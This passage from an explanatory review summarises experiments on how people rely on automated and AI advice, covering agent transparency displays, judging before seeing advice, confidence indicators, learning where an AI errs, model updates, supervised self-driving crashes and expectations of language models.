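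One group saw only a map showing the raw figures. The second also saw bar charts of the scores the system had calculated, and the third saw how it had calculated them. Every participant completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The system recommended the better vehicle 82.5% of the time. It erred when it missed or miscalculated the effect of some condition, so the extra information was sometimes wrong too.

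Recommendations raised the share of missions on which participants chose correctly from 85% to 89%, which was better than either the participants or the system did alone. The extra information had no significant effect overall. When the researchers analyzed the two kinds of mission separately, it improved accuracy to 91% on missions with a recommendation and made no detectable difference on those without.

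Gegoff and colleagues conclude that extra information was useful only alongside a recommendation. If it worked only by improving people's own judgement, it should also have helped them when they were deciding alone. But the benefit did not differ significantly between missions with and without a recommendation (p = 0.28), so the evidence for a difference is weak.

The result need not conflict with the Mars experiments, because the two studies withheld different things. Without world information, a Mars participant could not know about a dust storm. Gegoff's participants could always find everything they needed on the map, and in training they had chosen correctly 86% of the time from the map alone. The charts added the system's arithmetic, which people who can already do the sum need mainly to check the system's answer.

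The researchers had expected people to examine information more carefully when they had no recommendation to rely on. The results gave this slight support, as participants correctly judged whether the system's information was accurate on 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

Extra information also made participants more inclined to agree with recommendations in general, even as they got better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis that found a similar pattern. Its definition of transparency included showing the raw data behind advice. Transparency improved accuracy and situation awareness but also made people more dependent on the automation.

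### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The Mars participants all made their own decision before seeing the computer's recommendation. This may have protected them from some bad advice, but the experiments cannot show how much because every group did it. The same world information might help users less if a system displays its recommendation immediately.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested having people judge before seeing the AI's suggestion. This was one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick, habitual decisions and make people think. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation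 immediately, and some of these also saw how confident the AI was when it was uncertain. Participants in the forcing designs had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, participants who immediately saw its explanation followed its advice 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% with forcing. But people who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right.

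This last figure shows a limit of giving users the same picture as the AI, which is that the facts can be on the screen and still have little influence on the decision. Everyone had the photograph, and about half of the people working alone could find the right ingredient in it, but most of those who saw an AI's answer did not. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, likewise found that people went wrong more often when they saw incorrect AI suggestions than when they saw no suggestions.

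Forcing did not improve accuracy overall. Participants identified the right ingredient on 57% of all questions with forcing and 56% without it, both well below the AI's 75%. Forcing clearly helped on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that judging first works better than a 30-second wait.

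Researchers have since widely used judging first in experiments. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. This lets researchers measure how much the advice changed people's minds. Judging first has had mixed results as a protection against bad advice.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements in which some participants judged a case before receiving AI support and others afterwards. When the support was wrong, judgements made before seeing it were more accurate. When it was right, judgements made after seeing it were more accurate in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the larger second experiment. Because the experiments compared people who had seen the AI's assessment with people who had not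 yet seen it, they show that bad advice can distort a judgement, but not that people who judge first will keep to their judgement once they see the advice.

People who answer a question before seeing an AI's suggestion often still can't tell whether to accept it. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had initially got right (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). So when participants initially disagreed with the AI, they changed their answers about equally often whether it was right or wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so answering alone first may still have helped somewhat.

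People may be less likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are confident in their own. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 trials, from 27 people, in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Greater confidence in the first answer was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), after controlling for whether each answer was correct. This could partly explain the results of the Mars experiments, where seeing the weather may have made people surer of their decision to abort. The added confidence would help when it was justified, but a person who misread the weather might reject good advice just as confidently.

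Users of a language model can do more than accept or reject its answer. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 people to write customer-support dialogues with a model's help and a reference document for checking its responses. One of their forcing designs had users write their own response before seeing the model's. The forcing designs improved the overall quality of the text but did not significantly reduce the harm done by the model's fabrications. Some users who had written a correct answer added the model's text to the end, even when the two contradicted each other.

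## Showing the operator an automated agent's reasoning

An operator can know the facts of a situation without knowing how an automated system used them. For example, a ship's officer may see a storm on the chart but not know whether the system allowed for it when choosing a route. Researchers have tested whether displaying the system's reasoning helps, mostly in simulated military tasks where one operator supervises several vehicles. Designers of these displays often use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014.

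### Three levels of transparency

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model has one level of display for each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. An agent here is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Each display level also shows everything from the levels below it.

The first message in the table is invented. The second comes from *Agent Reasoning Transparency* by Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), and the third is an example in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024).

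| Level | What the display shows | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and plans | "Moving convoy to alternate route" |
| 2 | Its reasons, including constraints in the environment | "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" |
| 3 | Its predictions and how uncertain they are | "It is uncertain how fog will affect UV speed" |

(An IED is an improvised bomb, and a UV is an uninhabited vehicle.)

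Chen's group hypothesized that each level of display would support the matching level of awareness, but understanding an agent's reason is different from understanding the situation. An operator who reads the second message knows why the agent wants to leave the road, but not whether there is a bomb on it.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested the hypothesis with 45 students, who watched a simulated robot travel with a squad of soldiers and answered questions about it. One group of 15 saw icons showing the state of the robot's battery, communications and other resources. Another group also saw coloured zones where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground might affect the robot. The last group saw all of this plus the robot's predicted resources at the end of the trip and an indication of which zones were uncertain.

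The groups' average scores were 78%, 78% and 76% on questions that every group could answer from its display, such as which resources had last fallen. The abstract reports no significant differences, but the main text reports a significant result when the researchers tested four questions together (p = 0.014). No two groups differed significantly on any single question.

The differences were larger on questions about the zones. When Boyce and colleagues asked why a resource had fallen, students who saw the zones without predictions scored 86%, those who saw both scored 79%, and those who had only the icons scored 31%. Students with only the icons had no way of knowing the answer, so the researchers left such questions out of the main comparison as unfair. The gap shows that people can read a display, but not that they understand the situation beyond what is displayed.

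Students also ignored some of what they saw. When asked which parts of the display they had found useful, 11 of the 15 in the second group named the zones. In the group with predictions, only 3 named the zones and 12 named the basic status icons. Nobody named the predictions or the uncertainty markings. An operator may therefore get less from a level 3 display than from a level 2 display if the additions lead her to fall back on the simplest part of the screen.

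Boyce and colleagues consider the study only a pilot because it was so small. It also did not measure reliance, since the students only watched and never had to accept or reject anything.

### The convoy experiments

Wright and colleagues measured both awareness and reliance. Their participants, mostly students, supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. Each participant completed three half-hour missions. In each mission, a software agent called RoboLeader proposed six route changes for the participant to judge, of which four were right and two were wrong.

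Participants could work out the correct answer without RoboLeader. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the current road, and messages from a commander confirmed each hazard or reported that it had cleared. But participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats, ignore messages meant for other units, and answer questions about the situation. Someone who missed a message might not know that a hazard had cleared.

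The researchers divided 60 people into three groups of 20. In the "no reason" group, RoboLeader recommended a new route without explanation. In the "reason" group, it also named the hazard, as in the sample message above. In the "reason and time" group, it added how many hours earlier it had received the report of the hazard. Wright and colleagues were studying level 2 of the transparency model and varied only how much of the reasoning people saw, so the three groups do not correspond to the model's three levels.

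Another 60 people took part in a second experiment, in which everyone received more information about the task. The map now showed hazards on the proposed route as well as the current one, and RoboLeader's reasons covered all of these hazards and how it had weighed each one.

| | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions accepted (of 12) | Gap between acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
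| **Experiment 1: hazards on current route only** | | | |
| No reason | 3.25 (54%) | 11.2 (93%) | 39 points |
| Reason | 1.14 (19%) | 10.9 (91%) | 72 points |
| Reason and time | 2.65 (44%) | 11.3 (94%) | 50 points |
| **Experiment 2: hazards on both routes** | | | |
| No reason | 1.00 (17%) | about 8.2 (68%) | 52 points |
| Reason | 0.90 (15%) | about 8.2 (68%) | 53 points |
| Reason and time | 1.50 (25%) | about 8.9 (74%) | 49 points |

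The figures for right suggestions in the second experiment are inferred from participants' total scores, so they are approximate. (The 1.14 is also slightly odd, since the mean of 20 whole numbers should be a multiple of 0.05, but a small error there would not change the picture.)

In the first experiment, naming the hazard reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by almost two thirds (p = 0.001) and had little effect on acceptance of right ones. Adding these few words to a message produced the improvement expected from shared understanding. Participants varied widely. Of the 20 who were given no reasons, six accepted all six wrong suggestions and two accepted none. Among those given reasons, nine accepted none.

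A likely explanation is that the reason, unlike a bare recommendation, gave participants something to check. "Due to Potential IED" directs attention to one hazard, and a participant who remembers the commander reporting that hazard clear can see that the suggestion is out of date.

Adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit. The group that saw it accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the group that saw the reason alone (p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues had predicted this because they expected too much information to overload people. However, the age was a single number, and neither the workload ratings nor the eye-tracking measures showed a greater overall load. If anything, participants who saw the age reported less frustration and time pressure than those who saw only the reason.

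The researchers' other explanation, ambiguity, fits better. The display did not indicate how quickly reports of bombs went out of date. Participants who could not decide whether a six-hour-old report was a good reason to change route or too old to act on may have left the decision to RoboLeader. If so, a designer might fix the problem by explaining what a report's age means rather than removing the age from the display.

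Accepting a wrong suggestion in the first experiment may not have been a sign of overtrust. Wright and colleagues told participants that the proposed route was at least as safe as the current one, so a participant who was unsure whether a hazard had cleared could accept the change at little apparent risk, even if she thought poorly of RoboLeader. They would still have counted her choice as complacency.

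Decision times are inconclusive. The researchers treat a quick wrong acceptance as a possible sign of complacency, because the participant may have deliberated less. But they suggest that the reason group's slightly faster decisions overall could reflect better performance.

### Why reasons mattered less with fuller information

In the second experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted wrong suggestions. There was also much less overreliance to begin with. Without a reason from RoboLeader, participants accepted only one wrong suggestion in six, about as few as the group given reasons had accepted in the first experiment. Seeing hazards on the proposed route may have had much the same effect as being given a reason. It also meant that participants could no longer be sure a detour was safe.

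The additional facts made people reject good advice too. They turned down roughly three or four of the 12 correct suggestions, compared with about one in the first experiment. Average scores in all three groups were between 13.2 and 13.4 out of 18, compared with 14.1 to 15.7 in the first experiment. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 12.

With fuller information, people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions, but the effect on the gap between acceptance rates for correct and wrong suggestions was mixed. The gap rose from 39 to 52 points among people who received no reasons and fell from 72 to 53 among those who did. This comparison between experiments is loose, because the participants were different and weighing hazards on two routes is harder than checking one. Still, a short reason with a simple map produced the best decisions of any combination that Wright and colleagues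 tried.

It is unclear how much the reasons contributed to the poor results of the second experiment. The reasons were much longer than in the first experiment, and participants had to read them while hazards, cameras and messages competed for their attention. Brief reasons might have helped more, even with hazards on both routes.

### Reasons that reveal a system's mistakes

Mercado and colleagues (2016) studied people who used an agent's advice to plan missions for several uninhabited vehicles. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency made people use the advice more accurately without slowing them down or increasing their workload. They also say that information about uncertainty in the environment could help people accept correct advice.

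Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment separates right from wrong advice more clearly. Its task, in which people choose the better of two vehicles, came from *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, a later study from the same university. A decision aid, the Recommender, advised 131 students on 200 missions each and was right on 75% of them. On half the missions, the display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle. On the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, the scores it had calculated, and the conditions it had included.

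The fuller display exposed the Recommender's mistakes. For example, if the Recommender had missed rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart of the Recommender's calculation, so a participant could find the error by comparing the two.

Half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
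|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 85% | 72% |
| Fuller display | 91% | 73% |
| Basic display with confidence | 87% | 72% |
| Fuller display with confidence | 91% | 73% |

Transparency improved accuracy, as the paper's title says. Students without confidence information made the right choice on about 82% of missions with the basic display and 87% with the fuller one (calculated from the table). The same students had been right in 84% of practice trials without advice, so they may have done no better with the basic display than alone.

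But nearly all of the improvement came from participants accepting more correct recommendations, so the added transparency reduced underreliance and left overreliance almost unchanged. Participants still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even though the fuller display let them see where the calculation had gone wrong.

The fuller display made participants better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but it also made them readier to agree in general. Tatasciore and colleagues call the first measure sensitivity and the second bias. A rough calculation from the average scores suggests that if only sensitivity had risen, participants would have rejected about 80% of the wrong recommendations, up from about 75% by the same calculation. The greater readiness to agree cancelled almost all of that gain.

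Participants also decided about a second faster with the fuller display, rated their workload lower and reported more trust. They might have been checking the Recommender's calculation more efficiently. But we would also expect this pattern if some of them relied on its tidy charts rather than going back to the map, where a missed condition would show up.

A reason helped people reject wrong advice in the convoy task but not in the vehicle task. The tasks differ in many ways, including the time available and how good people were to start with, but one difference that may matter is what people had to do with the reason. In the convoy task, the reason named one hazard, which a single message from the commander could contradict. In the vehicle task, participants had to compare several conditions on a map with several numbers on a chart, and sometimes had to notice that something was missing.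 Finding a mistake was also not enough to justify rejecting the advice, because on a tenth of the missions where the recommendation was right, the Recommender had made a mistake that did not change the answer.

### Displaying the agent's confidence

A confidence display is more directly relevant to overtrust than a display of reasons, because it shows the operator when the system is likely to be wrong without her having to work this out from her knowledge of the system. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, the Recommender was right on 90% of the missions where it was "highly confident" and 60% of those where it was "somewhat confident". The researchers explained these percentages to participants during training.

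Participants used the information, but it did not improve their overall accuracy. When the Recommender was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its correct recommendations and rejected 64% of its wrong ones. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the correct ones and rejected 74% of the wrong ones. The information made them more willing to agree on the high-confidence missions and less willing on the others, but no better at identifying the wrong recommendations within either set.

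Low confidence had much the same effects with the basic display as with the fuller one. The researchers had hoped that it would prompt people to look more closely at the reasons, so that the two kinds of information would work better together than separately, but they found no sign of this.

Accepting wrong advice that carries a high-confidence label can be reasonable. Each block had 50 high-confidence missions, and a participant who accepted every recommendation on them would have been right 45 times. By calculation, participants who used their own judgement were right about 44 times. Accepting everything therefore does slightly better overall, even though it gives an overreliance rate of 100% on the five bad recommendations. Checking is worth the effort only if the operator can find the few bad recommendations without rejecting too many good ones.

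Confidence information has worked better in other conditions. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots who used an automated aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to accept bad advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But as Tatasciore and colleagues point out, that aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so the many pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice were using a good strategy. The same strategy would produce more mistakes than accepting everything if the operator were choosing between two vehicles with an aid that is right 60% of the time.

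Such a display is therefore most useful when it sharply separates good advice from bad. It also depends on the system's confidence reflecting its limits, at least in part. If the Recommender has no data about the rain, the rain will not lower its confidence, and an operator who has learned to relax when confidence is high will be particularly vulnerable to its errors.

### What the wider evidence adds

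Tatasciore and colleagues cite reviews of this research, including a 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, a systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), and a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023). Together these indicate that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

However, greater accuracy does not necessarily mean less overreliance. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants became more accurate but accepted almost as much bad advice as before. They describe a similar pattern in two of the laboratory's earlier experiments, where the benefits were greater when the advice was right than when it was wrong. All three experiments would count as successes in a review that pooled overall accuracy.

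Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) got a worse result. As transparency increased, participants agreed more readily with the automation, rejected less of its wrong advice, and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Loft supervised the 2024 experiment and also worked on this one, so a difference in outlook between laboratories is unlikely to explain the contrast. The details of a display evidently matter a good deal.

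The reliability of the system may also affect how well displayed reasoning prevents overreliance. In a 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues, participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the automation would be. Greater transparency helped them reject wrong advice in the low-reliability blocks but not in the high-reliability ones. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may not have examined the reasons closely when they expected the advice to be good. If so, displayed reasoning is least effective against overreliance on the systems that people have most reason to trust. Operators of these systems would see fewer errors but be more likely to accept each one.

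Most of these participants were students who received isolated recommendations. Tatasciore and colleagues report that experiments with experts in realistic simulators have generally found that transparency improves performance. Their examples include van de Merwe and colleagues' 2024 study of ship navigation and Skraaning and Jamieson's 2021 work on nuclear control rooms. They also draw a caution from each. Designers should be careful with transparency where decisions are urgent, as they can be when a ship must avoid a collision. Making control-room automation more transparent can also change who does which task and how the crew works together, with unexpected effects.

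The control-room evidence is also harder to apply to overreliance because expert operators often supervise automation and intervene when necessary, rather than approving one proposal at a time. Better plant performance could mean that they caught more of the automation's mistakes, followed good automation more closely, or understood the plant better themselves.

### Did better awareness cause better reliance?

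The transparency model implies that the display improves the operator's awareness, which then lets her rely on the agent appropriately. Boyce and colleagues measured awareness but not reliance, and Tatasciore and colleagues did the reverse. Wright and colleagues measured both, and in their first experiment awareness and reliance did not change together.

| Group | Wrong suggestions accepted | Perception score | Comprehension score | Projection score | Trust rating (12–84) |
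|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 3.25 | 1.35 | 11.40 | 1.90 | 58.6 |
| Reason | 1.14 | 0.10 | 13.15 | 3.85 | 54.4 |
| Reason and time | 2.65 | 3.85 | 11.20 | 6.15 | 61.6 |

People who saw only the reason accepted the fewest wrong suggestions but had the lowest perception scores. People who also saw the time scored highest on perception and projection but accepted wrong suggestions nearly as often as those who saw no reason. This suggests that general awareness of the situation is not enough to prevent overreliance.

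The displayed reasons were meant to support comprehension, and the reason group had the highest average at this level. The difference was not significant, but with 20 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reasons may still have helped people understand the hazards and so led them to reject bad suggestions.

The questions may also have measured the wrong kind of awareness. The perception questions were about people and objects around the convoy, the comprehension questions were about the reasons for the participant's own choices, and the projection questions were about the convoy's future safety. In Endsley's terms, this is mostly awareness of the task. To reject a bad suggestion, a participant needed to be aware of the agent, and in particular to know whether RoboLeader was acting on an old report. A participant could know this and still do badly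 on questions about the convoy's surroundings.

Trust ratings followed reliance more closely. The reason group reported the least trust, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that also saw the time, not with the group without reasons. This fits the idea that a good reason reduces overtrust by giving people grounds for criticism. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the missions, and someone who had just caught RoboLeader in several mistakes would presumably trust it less, so the lower trust could be a result of rejecting its suggestions rather than a cause. The link between trust and reliance also does not hold across experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues' fuller display raised trust but hardly changed the acceptance of wrong advice.

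A better test would look at individual decisions. Researchers could ask, just before each suggestion, whether the hazard was still present and what RoboLeader believed about it. If awareness is responsible for the improvement, people who answer correctly should reject wrong suggestions more often than people who see the same display and answer incorrectly. The researchers could also train some participants to notice cleared hazards without showing them any reasons, and see whether training alone had the same effect. (The questions might themselves prompt people to check, so some participants would need to do the task without them.)

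Relying too much on an agent might even improve situation awareness. Wright and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the time of each report scored well on perception because they neglected the route decisions. An operator who lets RoboLeader choose the route has more attention left for the cameras, and so knows more about what is happening around the convoy, even when the operator should have rejected that route.

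## Learning where the AI goes wrong

An operator has to read the displayed facts and reasons for every decision, but she can reuse what she learns from experience. If a ship's officer has received several bad routes, all of them in storms, she has learned part of the system's error boundary and can start choosing her own route in storms without looking at the system's reasons.

She doesn't need to know why the system does badly in storms. The developers may have trained it on too few of them, or its radar may work badly in heavy rain, but either way she should choose the route herself. An explanation may be less useful to her than a record of past failures. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that some explanations describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail, and that checking an explanation can take as long as doing the task.

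### What makes an error boundary easy to learn

Bansal and colleagues tested this kind of learning with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended a label, defective or not. The worker could accept the label or press a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn a good score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

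The researchers describe how one worker learned where the AI, called Marvin, went wrong. Each object had three visible features, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning about those, she made another mistake on a small red circle, and only then worked out that colour made no difference. She made most of her mistakes before round 45. Workers in general also came closer to the best possible score as the rounds went on.

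Workers scored higher when one rule described all of Marvin's errors (such as "red and square") than when they had to learn two ("red and square, or small and circle"). They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, even though the extra features had nothing to do with the errors. One likely reason is that more features allow more possible rules. If every feature has two values, objects with three features allow 12 rules that combine two features, such as "small and circle", and objects with five allow 40.

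Workers had the most trouble learning when Marvin's errors were partly random. In some versions, Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and always right on the rest. Workers found these versions harder, but the share who chose the best action still rose over time. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't. Workers barely improved in that version, and only about half of them chose the best action.

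Part of that last result may come from the payoffs. One wrong label cancels the earnings from four right ones, so accepting pays only when Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. On objects outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the version without randomness. A worker who gave up and always pressed the button therefore lost little. The experiment shows that people do badly when Marvin errs on both sides of the boundary, but it can't fully separate failing to learn the pattern from having little reason to use it.

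The game also gave players a free and perfect alternative to Marvin and immediate feedback on each decision, which real work often doesn't. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out people who weren't trying, but this probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn.

How random an error looks depends partly on what the user can see. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor and an AI system with different information about a patient. If the AI's errors depend on something missing from the doctor's screen, they will look random to the doctor. The weather-dependent failures in the Mars task would have looked random to participants who weren't shown the weather. Showing people more facts can therefore help them learn where the AI fails as well as judge the current case, but each added fact is also another feature to search through when looking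 for a pattern in the errors.

*Beyond Accuracy* found that two systems with the same accuracy can produce different team performance. Yet seven years later, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, still noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI error.

### When an update moves the boundary

A user's knowledge of where an AI goes wrong can become outdated when the developer improves the system. In a related 2019 paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues report that updating an AI that advises people can lower team performance, even if the new model is more accurate, when it makes new errors on cases where users had learned to trust the old one. They call an update backward compatible to the extent that the new model still gets right what the old one got right.

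The storm example shows how this can happen. The original system was right on 90% of 80 clear-weather voyages and 30% of 20 stormy ones. An officer who accepted its routes in clear weather and chose her own in storms, where she was right 60% of the time, got 84 of the 100 voyages right. Suppose an update raises the system's accuracy to 90% in storms but lowers it to 85% in clear weather.

| | Old system, officer rejects storm routes | New system, officer keeps her habits | New system, officer accepts everything |
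|---|---|---|---|
| System right on its own | 78 | 86 | 86 |
| Bad routes accepted | 8 of 22 | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Good routes rejected | 6 of 78 | 18 of 86 | 0 of 86 |
| Voyages right | 84 | 80 | 86 |

The system has improved by 8 voyages, and the officer's results have fallen by 4. Her overreliance rate has risen from 36% to 86%, although her behavior has not changed. She would now get the best results by accepting everything the system suggests.

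The update would also look harmless by the usual measure of compatibility, which is the share of the old system's successes that the new system repeats. At best, the new system gets right 74 of the 78 voyages the old one got right, or 95%. The damage comes from the other four, all in clear weather, where the officer has stopped checking.

She would have trouble learning any of this from experience. In 80 clear-weather voyages she would see about 12 bad routes instead of 8, and the old system would have produced 12 or more by chance about one time in ten. She would see even less evidence of the improvement in storms, because she rejects those routes and may never find out that they were good. Someone who wrongly distrusts a system in some kind of case can continue to distrust it indefinitely, because she collects no evidence against her belief. If she wrongly trusted it, she might notice the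 resulting failures.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of the updates paper, argues for keeping an updated system compatible with users' expectations. One method is to penalize the model during training for errors on cases the old model got right. This can reduce accuracy. Suppose the developer of the route system could instead release a fully compatible update that stayed at 90% in clear weather and reached only 40% in storms. The system would be right on 80 voyages rather than 86, but the officer would still be right on 84. The compatible update is better only for officers who don't change their habits, so the choice depends on how quickly users relearn, which a developer can't find out by testing the model alone.

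### Teaching people when to defer

Users who learn by trial and error make serious mistakes while they learn. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar and colleagues (2021) proposed moving these mistakes into a training session before people work with the AI. People practise deciding whether to rely on the AI on selected examples and get feedback.

To select the examples, the researchers assumed that a person starts with a general idea of when to rely on the AI, applies each lesson to new cases that closely resemble it, and otherwise falls back on her original idea. A good set of examples therefore covers the cases where that idea is wrong. For instance, an officer who already doubts the system in storms would learn nothing from another storm example, but might learn from one involving fog.

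About half of the people who took the training correctly identified where the AI went wrong, and their performance improved as a result. The rest missed the pattern, even though the examples were chosen to teach it.

An average would hide this split. If half of the officers in the original storm example learned about storms and the rest kept accepting everything, they would on average accept 15 of the 22 bad routes and reject 3 of the 78 good ones, with 81 voyages right. But those who learned would accept 8 bad routes and reject 6 good ones, while the others would accept all 22 bad routes and reject no good ones. Learning the boundary prevents bad decisions but also leads officers to reject some good advice, because the system is sometimes right in storms.

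Developers could also tell users where the system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test an AI on subgroups of cases and give users short descriptions of how it performs on each. This requires less of users than practice does, but developers must first find the weak subgroups, and users must act on a written description even when their own experience suggests that the system works well.

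### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A driving study gives reason to doubt that they will. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Each supervised a car that drove itself behind another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After the car had driven almost faultlessly for 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

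In the first experiment, the test car braked by itself, and only 6 of 30 drivers steered away. In the other two, it neither braked nor gave a warning, so the driver had to act. Of the 76 drivers in these experiments, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

The drivers had been warned that this could happen. In the second experiment, a two-page manual explained that the system had limitations and that the driver was responsible for safety, and 5 of 16 drivers crashed (31%). In the third, drivers attended classroom training about a week beforehand on the kinds of obstacle the car would not handle, and 16 of 60 crashed (27%). The groups are too small and too different for a close comparison, but detailed instruction didn't solve the problem.

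Watching the road didn't prevent crashes either. The car reminded drivers to look ahead if they glanced away too long, and the five who crashed in the second experiment had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. In the third experiment, half of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and they crashed about as often as the others. In terms of Endsley's three levels, these drivers perceived the obstacle but wrongly projected that the car would avoid it. One of them reported that they had been about to steer but expected the car to go round the bag.

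*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a closer study of the same 76 drivers, reports that 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle crashed, and some of them never put their hands on the wheel.

According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 74% of the drivers who avoided the obstacle had either expected the car to intervene or been unsure whether it would. A driver may therefore not need an accurate model of the car's limits, as long as she has enough doubt to act when the car does not.

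Other details weaken the explanation that attentive drivers crashed because they held a false belief. An earlier analysis, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road earlier in the drive. High trust could have caused both the inattention and the crash, but inattention might also have made some drivers slower to understand what they were seeing. Drivers rated their trust only after the event, when those who had just had to prevent a crash had good reason to give the car a low rating. Some of those who crashed remarked that this was a controlled test in which hitting the object probably wasn't dangerous, so people might react differently to a real car on a real road.

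What the drivers experienced probably mattered more than what the trainers told them. Workers in the assembly-line game saw Marvin fail repeatedly and could work out a pattern. Most of the drivers saw the car succeed for half an hour, which didn't show whether it could handle obstacles. In the second experiment, the car made one mistake halfway through the drive, when it drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car steered back by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. They may have taken this as evidence that the car corrects its own errors. A better test of training would let some drivers practise with an obstacle that the car fails to avoid, as Mozannar and colleagues did with wrong advice, and compare them with drivers who were only told about it.

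### Why language models are harder to learn

Marvin's objects had a few visible features, and Marvin's errors followed a rule. Users can ask a language model almost anything, and nobody can list the features of a question that determine whether the answer will be right, so users have to guess from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

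Researchers asked participants in an online survey how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each participant how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. The survey didn't name the model. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

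For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The changes that did occur were consistent, and BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict them fairly well. Its predictions suggest that people react more to failure than to success, with an average chance of a changed estimate of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people who saw a model fail an easy question about colours also doubted that it could do hard chemistry, but seeing it answer correctly did little to change their expectations.

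This is a reasonable way to judge a person, but it works less well for a language model. Meta's Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. In another case, it correctly tracked which positions the players on a football team had swapped, but failed on an almost identically worded question. Both times, seeing the first answer made people more confident about the second. The football example resembles the version of the assembly-line game that most workers failed, because the two questions look the same to a user but the model gets only one of them right.

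Vafa and colleagues also show that a model can match or beat another on every question and still serve people worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. Users correctly rely on the first model only for arithmetic. They see the second model handle the harder calculus, assume it can do the easier kind, and give it all three types of question. With 100 questions of each type, the first model answers 100 questions with no errors and the second answers 300 with 100 errors.

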